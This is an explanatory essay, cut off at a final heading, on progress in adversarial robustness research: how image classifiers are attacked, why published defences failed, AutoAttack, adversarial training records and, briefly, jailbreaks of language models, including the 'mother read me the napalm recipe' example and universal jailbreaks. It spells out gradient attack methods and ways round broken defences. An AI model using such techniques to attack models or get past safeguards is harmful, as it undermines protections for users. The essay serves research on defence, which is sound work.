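# What slow progress in adversarial robustness research shows about tractability

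## The question and the terms it needs

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one category, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Since 2013 they have known that an attacker can make a classifier name the wrong category, often with high confidence, by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

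A child who recognises the original cat also recognises the altered one, and early observers expected machines to catch up soon. In an early post, OpenAI described these altered inputs as a concrete safety problem "that can be addressed in the short term", though it said this would take serious research. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from FAR.AI, reports that people working on AI safety often assumed the problem would solve itself as systems grew more capable. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher known for breaking proposed defences, asked the audience of his talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* whether the field had made any progress at all. The literature has since passed 13,000 papers, but the best image classifiers still get about a quarter of test images wrong when an attacker can change the pixels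 slightly.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a related weakness. Users can phrase a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warned in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that another decade of work on such problems might produce no meaningful progress. Yet from that same year, after roughly two years of concentrated work, developers made some of these attacks much harder, though not impossible, to find by placing layers of screening programs around a language model.

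The contrast matters to anyone deciding where research effort should go. Someone who looked only at the image record could have concluded that robustness was intractable and moved on to something else. Whether that conclusion was sound depends on what they meant by "robustness" and "intractable", each of which has several meanings.

### One altered photograph

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye makes one from a photograph of a cat, targeting Inception v3, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. The classifier receives the photograph as 268,203 numbers, three colour values for each pixel in a 299 by 299 grid. Athalye picks a wrong label at random, "guacamole", and looks for a small change to those numbers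 that will make the classifier choose that label.

The search uses the same calculus that trains the network. In training, a program works out how a small change to each of the network's internal weights would affect the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how a small change to each colour value would affect the probability of "guacamole". The answer, one number per colour value, is the gradient. Writing x for the original picture, x̂ for the altered copy, ŷ for the wrong label and α for the step size, the attack repeats two operations:

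1. x̂ ← x̂ + α · ∇ log P(ŷ | x̂), which moves every colour value in the direction that makes "guacamole" more probable;
2. x̂ ← clip(x̂, x − ε, x + ε), which pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.

With ε set to 2/255, Athalye's printed losses correspond to a "guacamole" probability of about 1.5% at step 10, 56% at step 20 and 99% at step 100. The picture still looks like the same cat to a person.

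*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why such tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. No value moves by more than ε, but the effect grows with the number of values. For a picture the size of Athalye's cat and ε = 2/255, the sum rises by about 2,100 times m. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear to fail for the same reason. That may not be the whole explanation, and Rando and colleagues say that the field has struggled to understand fully why the weakness exists.

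Two papers from 2013 opened this line of work, and they addressed rather different problems. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper cited here from its 2017 posting, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. Their attacker lowers the detector's "malicious" score step by step while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. They also accounted for the fact that a real attacker can feasibly add content to a PDF but not remove it.

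Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which grew out of curiosity about how networks represent images. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on every network. In one set of altered pictures, the classifier AlexNet labelled everything an ostrich. Adversarial changes did far more damage than random noise in a comparison on handwritten digits. Noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left the classifier right 51% of the time, while an adversarial change about one-sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

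### Threat models, bounds and scores

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and what counts as a successful attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible to refute or trivially false.

In most image research, the attacker may make any change that stays within a perturbation bound, written ε. The ℓ∞ version of the bound limits the change to each colour value separately. A digital image usually stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value at once by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 version limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of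 the squared individual changes.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses attack budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small photographs in ten categories. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only about 2.3/255. The attacker may also use the whole ℓ2 budget to shift one value by half its range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget.

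A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and observe the answers. Usage varies, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds "grey-box" for partial knowledge and "no-box" for an attacker without even direct access. Restricting access offers only partial protection. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fool another, so an attacker can develop them on a substitute model.

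Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a long-standing rule in cryptography. They allow the defender a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it through queries, as with an encryption key. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works, and they consider tests without adaptive attacks of very little use. The order of moves explains much of the difficulty. According to Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the defender usually wins if the attacker has to commit first, because the defender can train on the attacks. Defence becomes extremely hard when the defender commits first and the attacker can react.

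Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier f labels correctly under every permitted change: f(x + δ) = y for all δ within the bound, where x is the image and y is its true label. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers report the share still labeled correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit by counting only the images for which researchers can prove, sometimes only with a stated probability, that no attack within the bound succeeds.

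For language models, the corresponding attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a user who says that his mother used to read him the recipe for napalm at bedtime. The talk draws a parallel with attacks on images, since in both cases the model looks well behaved on ordinary inputs but people want it to behave well in the worst case. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works across most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as making chemical weapons. It is much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works for one question.

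### What "intractable" can mean

Tractability is the progress to expect from one more unit of work. If P(W) is the progress a field has made after W researcher-years, its tractability at that point is the expected value of P(W + 1) − P(W). This quantity concerns the next researcher-year, though a long and disappointing history is evidence about it. People who call a problem intractable may be making any of three claims.

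They may mean that the problem is impossible, in that no method, known or unknown, could meet the standard. CleverHans' *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), a post on the blog of a software library for testing attacks, speculated about whether anyone can ever expect a completely effective defence. Failed attempts alone cannot establish impossibility. That takes a proof, which holds only under its assumptions about the attacker and what counts as success. Even a sound proof that no perfect defence exists would not rule out defences that stop most attacks.

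A weaker claim is that the problem is impossible with present methods. Past failures are evidence for it, especially if the failed methods differed in substance, but one new idea can prove it wrong. Carlini's 2022 comparison with cryptography fits this claim. Designing a secure cipher is also hard, but six years of work produced AES, which he called basically perfect. After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, undergraduates were still breaking defences. The general difficulty of defence does not explain this difference.

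The third claim is economic. More work may still bring gains, but they would take so much effort that the next year of work would do more good elsewhere. Judging this claim requires knowing the recent rate of progress and having some idea of the alternatives. The claim can be true even of a problem that someone eventually solves. A funder who accepts it will move money to other problems. A funder who believes only that present methods are exhausted should pay for unfamiliar ideas in the same field, and one who believes the problem is impossible to solve should help design systems that can tolerate a model's failures.

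Computer scientists also call a calculation intractable when it would take too long to carry out. Croce and colleagues use this sense when they say that exact robust accuracy is in general intractable to compute. Their claim is about measuring a finished model and does not imply that a robust one is impossible to build.

### Which robustness?

A claim of intractability must also specify what is intractable. Carlini's 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, which makes the cipher comparison, lists three things researchers might want to improve.

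General-purpose robustness means reliable performance on difficult inputs that nobody designed to deceive. RobustBench has a separate ranking for something close to this, based on average accuracy on pictures with naturally occurring kinds of damage.

A model is robust against worst-case attack if no permitted input makes it fail, however unlikely that input is. Carlini and colleagues illustrate how this differs from random testing with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but a determined search may find one. Pixel bounds mainly concern this kind of robustness. Goodfellow describes them as defining a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but is not a model of real security.

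Robustness against practical attacks concerns attackers who want something from a deployed system and have limited time, money and access. A defence can succeed by making an attack take more of these than it is worth. Carlini wrote "we still have a chance!" beside only this aim on his slides, and asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

The threat model and the standard of success together make up the problem formulation, and small changes to it alter the task. Athalye alters a picture of a cat so that a classifier labels it guacamole, but the picture no longer fools the classifier when he rotates it by 22.5 degrees. He makes one that works at rotations of up to 45 degrees either way by averaging the gradient over random rotations and raising the limit on how much each pixel can change from 2/255 to 8/255. An attacker who cannot control the camera angle thus faces a harder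 problem than one who edits the file.

Researchers disagree about how well the standard formulation represents the real problem. Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel bounds match real threats poorly, but think that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. This argument is persuasive when the realistic attacker can do everything the bounded one can, but less so when the attacker cannot access the weights or risks losing an account. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the images that RobustBench's standard attack produces. But catching a fixed attack is a modest achievement, and Rando and colleagues point out that newer attacks defeated earlier detectors of adversarial images.

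### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

- 2013: Biggio and colleagues publish their attack on malware detectors, and Szegedy and colleagues theirs on image classifiers.
- 2014: Goodfellow and colleagues propose a fast one-step attack and use it for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated along the way.
- 2017: Researchers propose adversarial training against stronger attacks of many steps.
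- 2019: Carlini and colleagues publish advice on testing defences, and other researchers propose new certified defences.
- 2020: RobustBench begins to rank image classifiers under a common attack.
- 2022: Carlini gives his talk on the crisis in the field.
- 2023: Researchers begin to search for jailbreaks automatically, by optimising strings of text that they append to a request.
- 2025: Rando and colleagues publish their warning, and developers present layered classifiers for language models.
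- 2026: Work on layered classifiers continues, as does outside testing of deployed systems.

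## How many papers were written, and how many defences held up

People who say that researchers have tried hard to fix adversarial examples usually point to the size of the literature. Many of the figures go back to a list of papers that Nicholas Carlini kept on his website. In a 2018 reading guide, last updated in November 2019, Carlini described the list as unfiltered and said it had more than 1,000 papers. By 2021 Croce and colleagues gave a figure of more than 3,000, and in his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* Carlini spoke of more than 9,000.

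The list stopped in September 2025 at 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation. By 1 September 2026 the university had added 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month, compared with an average of about 180 a month between late 2019 and September 2025. The two lists select papers differently, so the rise may not be real, but nothing suggests that researchers have lost interest.

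### What the lists count

The Waseda group trained a simple text classifier on Carlini's entries and now uses it to score new papers on the preprint server arXiv. In tests on papers held back from training, the classifier almost always ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it. The continuation includes every paper with a score of 40% or more, so some of its entries are, by the classifier's estimate, slightly more likely not to belong.

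The entries for August 2026 show how broad the subject has become, with attacks on malware detectors, speech systems, financial risk models and robots. Several concern poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data rather than the input. Many are about language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. One entry with a score of 73% is about using machine learning to protect websites from malicious database commands, and its title does not mention attacks on the model. A minority of the papers are about defending image classifiers.

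*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer estimate of the work on defences. To build a test of whether language models can break published defences, the researchers started with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to arXiv in ten years. A word-based filter left just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. GPT-4o, a language model, then picked out 1,652 of these that might propose or discuss a defence, only about one in six. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers set this second filter to let in doubtful cases.

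They next discarded papers without public code and read the rest by hand, looking for defences that differed from one another, which left 211 papers. When they tried to run the code, most of it failed within a few hours, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions, leaving 46 papers. Code that fails to run makes a defence hard for anyone else to check, though they stress that it does not make the paper wrong.

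### Attack papers and defence papers

If only a sixth of the papers concern defences, the rest include surveys, theory, and papers that the first filter should have rejected, as well as attacks. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) measured the split between attack and defence more directly, by classifying the works cited in 16 overviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 across the 15 for which Zhang could calculate it.

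These ratios depend heavily on which overviews are included. One overview of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defences, while one of certified defences cites 19 attack papers and 162 defences. Counting duplicates, the ratio for the 16 overviews would drop to about 1.1 to 1 without the first and rise to about 1.9 to 1 without the second. Surveys of adversarial examples also differ. A 2020 survey on object recognition cites 27 attacks and 45 defences, while a 2026 survey of visual attacks in the physical world cites 56 attacks and 31 defences.

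Zhang acknowledges that the figures are based on the papers that overviews cite, which may not reflect what the field produces. The figures also cover topics such as privacy that have little to do with adversarial examples. But the split between attacks and defences varies by venue in a way that is relevant to image classifiers. Attacks outnumber defences by more than four to one among the cited papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, while defences are slightly ahead among those from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main general machine learning conferences.

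An attack paper can still help defenders by showing which defences do not work. Zhang accepts the argument that a young field should first map how systems fail for some topics, but finds it less convincing for adversarial examples, since researchers have already spent years on the mapping. Either way, anyone who wants to know how much work went into solving the problem should start with the defence papers and ask how many of the defences worked.

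### Ten detectors

By 2017 researchers had made so little headway in getting classifiers to label altered images correctly that several groups tried to detect and reject those images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked all ten methods from the first seven papers to propose this. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to classify. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew how its designers had trained it, and one with full access to it.

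One of the ten methods adds an "adversarial" category to the classifier and retrains it on altered digits. The retrained classifier flagged 98.5% of the altered digits made by an attacker who did not know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack directly on the retrained classifier. The attack succeeded every time, and the change to each picture had to be only about 10% larger.

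Of the ten methods, five added no robustness against the fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six did much worse than their designers had reported, even when the attacker made no special effort to evade them. The designers had mostly tested against weaker attacks, so they had measured how well a detector recognised the output of those attacks.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

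A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found a common reason weak defences passed their tests. The paper examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what it called obfuscated gradients.

The usual attack, like the one on the cat photograph, follows the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier any more reliable. Suppose the defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the classifier receives it. Values of 49, 50 and 51 all become 64, so a very small change to 50 has no effect, the gradient is zero, and the attack stays where it started. But if the attacker lowers the value from 50 to 47, the defence rounds it to 32 instead of 64, which turns a change of 3, well within the usual bound of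 8, into a change of 32. No attack succeeds in the test, although plenty of harmful changes are available.

Rounding produces a shattered gradient, one that is missing or wrong. Some defences make random changes to each picture, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Others pass the picture through so many stages of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use. A designer may cause any of these problems by accident.

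Athalye and colleagues had a way to attack each type of defence. For rounding, the attacker runs the defence as normal but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step were absent. This works because the rounded picture is close to the original, so the gradient is slightly inaccurate but still points in a useful direction. For random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. For long computations, the attacker rewrites the search to avoid the troublesome part.

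With these methods Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, the 2017 method that trains against multi-step attacks, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of about 8/255. The attacks did not contradict its designers' claims. The other, a variant of that method, kept only 15% at about half that bound.

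The paper also lists signs of obfuscated gradients. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. An attacker with full access to a model can always ignore that access, so a white-box attack that does worse has failed to use the gradient properly. Another sign is a defence that seems to resist an attacker who may change the picture without limit. Such an attacker should always succeed, because any picture can be turned into a picture of something else, so the test has failed and the defence is probably not robust.

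### Thirteen defences whose designers had tried harder

Defenders responded to this criticism by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of designers who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to see whether better testing had produced better defences.

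Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences. Most of the defended classifiers did no better under attack than a baseline without the defence. The attacks used only well-known tools and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The team sent its findings to all the designers, and everyone who answered agreed that the attacks worked.

The designers had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Some had also combined their defence with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either alone, but in many of these cases Tramèr and colleagues found it weaker than adversarial training alone. One defence, called k-Winners Take All, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the predictions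 change abruptly and the gradient doesn't help an attacker. Its designers intended this effect, although Athalye and colleagues had warned against it two years earlier.

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that the defences in the thirteen papers had failed in much the same way as those of 2018, even though their designers had argued at length that obfuscated gradients did not explain their results. He had expected the answer to the title's question to be "undeniably", and he did see progress in the testing, since ten of the papers included an adaptive attack.

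### AutoAttack

If each defence needs its own attack, and its designers are not good at finding one, published results are hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced a partial solution called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, so anyone who runs it on a given model should get nearly the same result.

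Two of AutoAttack's four attacks improve on projected gradient descent, the standard attack of repeated steps and clipping used on the cat photograph. Someone has to choose that attack's step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. The two improved attacks start with large steps to explore widely. At set points they check whether at least three-quarters of the recent steps have helped and whether the best result is still improving. If either check fails, they halve the step size and continue from the best picture so far.

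The two versions differ in the quantity they try to increase. The first uses cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training, which has a weakness when a classifier is extremely confident. Write z_i for the score that a classifier gives to category i, p_i for the resulting probability, and y for the correct category. The gradient of the error is then

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

If p_y is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, every term becomes zero. A designer can cause this simply by multiplying all the scores by a large number, which does not change a single decision. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients had almost entirely vanished in this way. When they divided its scores by a constant, the standard attack began to work. The second version of the attack therefore uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same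 whatever number multiplies them all:

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_{π1} − z_{π3}),

where z_{π1} and z_{π3} are the highest and third-highest scores. AutoAttack uses a close variant of this that aims at particular wrong categories.

The third attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, so a defence cannot stop it just by spoiling the gradient. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks found no successful change.

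Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case the accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. Most of the models lost less than that, so the result is milder than those of Athalye and Tramèr. The sample included many forms of adversarial training, which Croce and Hein called one of the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. Designers who used adversarial training tended to overstate their results somewhat, whereas many of the more novel defences did not work at all.

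RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for robustness. To keep its scores reliable, RobustBench excludes classifiers that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run their own search on each input. Croce and colleagues explain that these features usually make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They also accept results from other attacks and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

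AutoAttack is only a minimum test, as Croce and Hein themselves say, and Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. But it let researchers measure the best surviving defences the same way each year, and the record of robust accuracy in the next section relies on that consistency.

### A defence that a minus sign defeated

Researchers kept publishing broken defences even after a standard test existed. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre, which filters each picture before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%, at a bound of 8/255. Their tests included AutoAttack.

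Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found strong signs of a faulty test in the Sabre paper. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre was right 84% of the time without an attack and 96% of the time under one. On another test, it kept about 93% accuracy at a bound of 0.5, or half the full range, which lets an attacker turn any picture plain grey so that nobody can tell what it showed.

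Carlini broke the published code by changing one line. Diallo and Patras then revised the code, and he broke the revision as well. This happened three times.

| Release of Sabre's code | Change Carlini made for the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First | Removed an unnecessary approximation of the gradient | 0% |
| Second | Added an approximation where a faulty rounding step reversed the gradient | 0%, on a model he trained himself |
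| Third | Switched off a rounding step while searching for the change | 0% |
| Fourth | Added a minus sign, to step in the opposite direction | 4% |

He showed the last of these in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right, which is not a measure of robustness. When he ran the attack supplied with the code on some of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, so the attack was helping the classifier. He added a minus sign, which reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 5%, close to the figure in his paper. That fix broke only the fourth release of the code, and breaking the first release took a different one-line change.

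Diallo and Patras replied that they had understood an adaptive attack to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed specifically for Sabre to future work. They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. He is clearly right about this, because a real attacker with white-box access is free to ignore any of the information it provides.

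Sabre is one case, which Carlini presented as an anecdote. It matters mainly because it passed review at a leading conference in 2024, six years after Athalye and colleagues described this kind of failure. Carlini added that people know more about testing image classifiers than about testing anything else in adversarial machine learning.

### What a paper count can stand for

The re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020 covered 32 defences, and 30 of them failed at least in part. We can't apply that rate to the whole literature, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, which left out most variations on adversarial training, the method that has held up best. But Athalye and colleagues took every defence from one conference that met their criteria, and Carlini and Wagner took the first detection papers to appear, so a search for easy targets can't explain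 those results. The 22 defences in the 2018 and 2020 studies had also passed peer review at leading conferences, and defences that never passed it are unlikely to be better.

Most defences have never been re-examined in this way. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, while their filter found 1,652 possible defence papers. They explain that researchers do not consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so papers tend to break eight or more at once. Researchers may never attack a defence that is neither well known nor typical of a wider failure.

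The count also includes near-copies as separate attempts. Carlini and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training whose differences affect how to train the model but not how to attack it, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on the others. Such variants can still add up to an improvement, as small refinements do in engineering, but fifty failed variants are not evidence that fifty different ideas have failed.

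Incentives help explain this pattern. Carlini says that in 2020 each of the three main machine learning conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred submissions on defences and had too few reviewers who knew how to check them. A researcher who had spent six months on a defence had little reason to try to break it, because breaking it would leave nothing to publish. Reviewers also preferred defences that claimed high accuracy against every kind of attacker, and rejected sound papers that claimed less. Zhang sees a related imbalance between attack papers, which need to show one failure, and defence papers, which need to show that a defence holds up across many models and attackers.

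A count of papers is therefore reasonable evidence of how much attention a problem has received, and it can support a rough guess at the labour involved. If each of the 1,652 possible defence papers took one person six months, they would represent about 800 years of work, though most papers have several authors and the filter let in some that are not about defences. The count is much weaker evidence of how many different approaches researchers have tried and tested properly, which is what we need to know to judge tractability. The nearest figure for that is the 211 defences that Carlini and colleagues identified by hand as distinct, which excludes any defence whose designers did not publish their code.

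## Training image classifiers to resist small pixel changes

Adversarial training held up better than almost any other defense in the re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020, and the top-ranked classifiers on RobustBench all depend on it. The method alters each training image to fool the classifier, then trains the classifier on the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single-step attack to make these changes. In 2017, Madry and colleagues switched to an attack with many small steps, and later work builds on their version.

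### One round of training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to each picture:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y its correct label, f_θ the classifier with weights θ, L the error, and E the average over training pictures. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the picture, to maximise the error while keeping δ within the bound ε, again 8/255. The defender then adjusts θ to minimise this maximised error, averaged over the training pictures.

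Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, so designers replace it with a short search. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical recipe, which the training program repeats for each batch of one or two thousand pictures:

1. Add a random change δ to each picture, within the bound.
2. Work out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error, and move every value by α = 2/255 in the harmful direction. In symbols, δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y))), where "proj" pulls back any value that has left the permitted range.
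3. Repeat the second step until there have been ten such moves.
4. Keep the attacked pictures as they are, and adjust the weights to reduce the error on them.

The red value of 120 in the earlier example can range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the harmful direction is up, the next moves take it to 125, 127 and then 128, the upper limit. Ten moves of 2 add up to 20, more than the range's full width of 16, so the search has enough moves to cross from one side to the other if the harmful direction changes.

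The attack always targets the current weights, so the training pictures change as the classifier improves. But the classifier learns to resist only the changes that the bound permits, because the formula does not reward resistance to larger changes or to different kinds, such as rotation.

Many recent recipes, including this one, use a modified error called TRADES in the fourth step. It combines the ordinary error on the untouched picture with a penalty for any difference the attack makes to the classifier's output. Designers can adjust the penalty's weight to trade accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy under attack.

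The inner search makes training take much more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measure this in forward passes, each of which runs one picture through the classifier once. Ordinary training uses the equivalent of about three forward passes per picture, one to get an answer and two to work out how to change the weights. In adversarial training, each of the ten attack moves takes two forward passes, the classifier's answer on the untouched picture takes one, and the final adjustment takes six, for a total of 27, or nine times as many as ordinary training. Several groups designed versions that need less computation in 2019 and 2020, but RobustBench lists their robust accuracies at only 41% to 45%, about the same as the 2017 original.

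### The record on CIFAR-10

Madry and colleagues' method was 47% accurate under the attacks of 2018 and is 44.04% accurate under AutoAttack. An ordinary classifier labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none of the attacked ones. The table shows how the record has risen since, using RobustBench's figures as of April 2026.

| Classifier | Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Pictures added to the CIFAR-10 training set |
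|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Unlabelled photographs |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Photographs from outside CIFAR-10 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic images |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images |

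CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and most of the progress came from finding more. Carmon and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to guess labels for unlabelled photographs, then trained on those too. Their entry is 15 points above that of Madry and colleagues, but the extra photographs do not account for the whole difference, because TRADES had already reached 53.08% without them, also in 2019.

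The sources of the 2020 gain are easier to separate because Gowal and colleagues entered several classifiers. One had the same network design as Carmon's and scored 62.76%, so about half of the six-point gain came from changes to the training recipe and the other half from a larger network. When they trained the larger network without outside photographs, its robust accuracy was 57.14%, almost nine points lower than with them.

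Wang and colleagues then used the same network design as Gowal's best classifier but replaced the outside photographs with synthetic images. These came from diffusion models, programs that learn from a set of pictures to turn random noise into new pictures of the same kind. The quality of the images seems to have mattered more than their number. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues had trained the same network on 100 million synthetic images from an earlier generator and reached 66.10%. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with half as many. Later in 2023, Peng and colleagues adjusted the network design and gained another 0.4 points.

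Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up both the network and its training. Their best classifier has 366 million weights, and its training used 500 million pictures, counting repeats. But 0.9 of the three percentage points they gained over Wang's result required no additional computing. They found that Wang's network was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59%.

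*MeanSparse* (2024) reached a higher score for a while with an add-on for classifiers that have already gone through adversarial training. The add-on removes small variations around the average in the values passed between a network's layers. The idea is that these variations matter little to the classifier's answer but carry much of the attacker's change. With the add-on, Bartoldson's classifier scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. But removing small variations can spoil the gradients an attack uses, much as rounding does, so RobustBench also gives the result of an attack that calculates its gradients through an approximation of the add-on. That attack lowered the score to 73.10%.

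The same thing happened to two other classifiers, one of them on CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 categories.

| Test and original classifier | Without the add-on | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

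In all three cases, an apparent gain of one or two points became a small loss. These failures were much milder than Sabre's because the underlying classifiers were already robust. But when yearly gains are only two or three points, a testing error of this size can be mistaken for a year's progress.

Progress on harder image datasets has also been slow. According to RobustBench, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 42.66%, up from 36.88% in October 2020. On ImageNet, which has larger images, *MeanSparse* reported an increase from 59.56% to 59.64% under AutoAttack. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 figures are not directly comparable, because ImageNet tests usually limit pixel changes to 4/255, half the CIFAR bound.

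In April 2026, none of the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench was newer than 2024, and the public ranking had not changed for almost two years. Better classifiers may exist, because the ranking includes only those that someone has submitted.

### How fast the error fell

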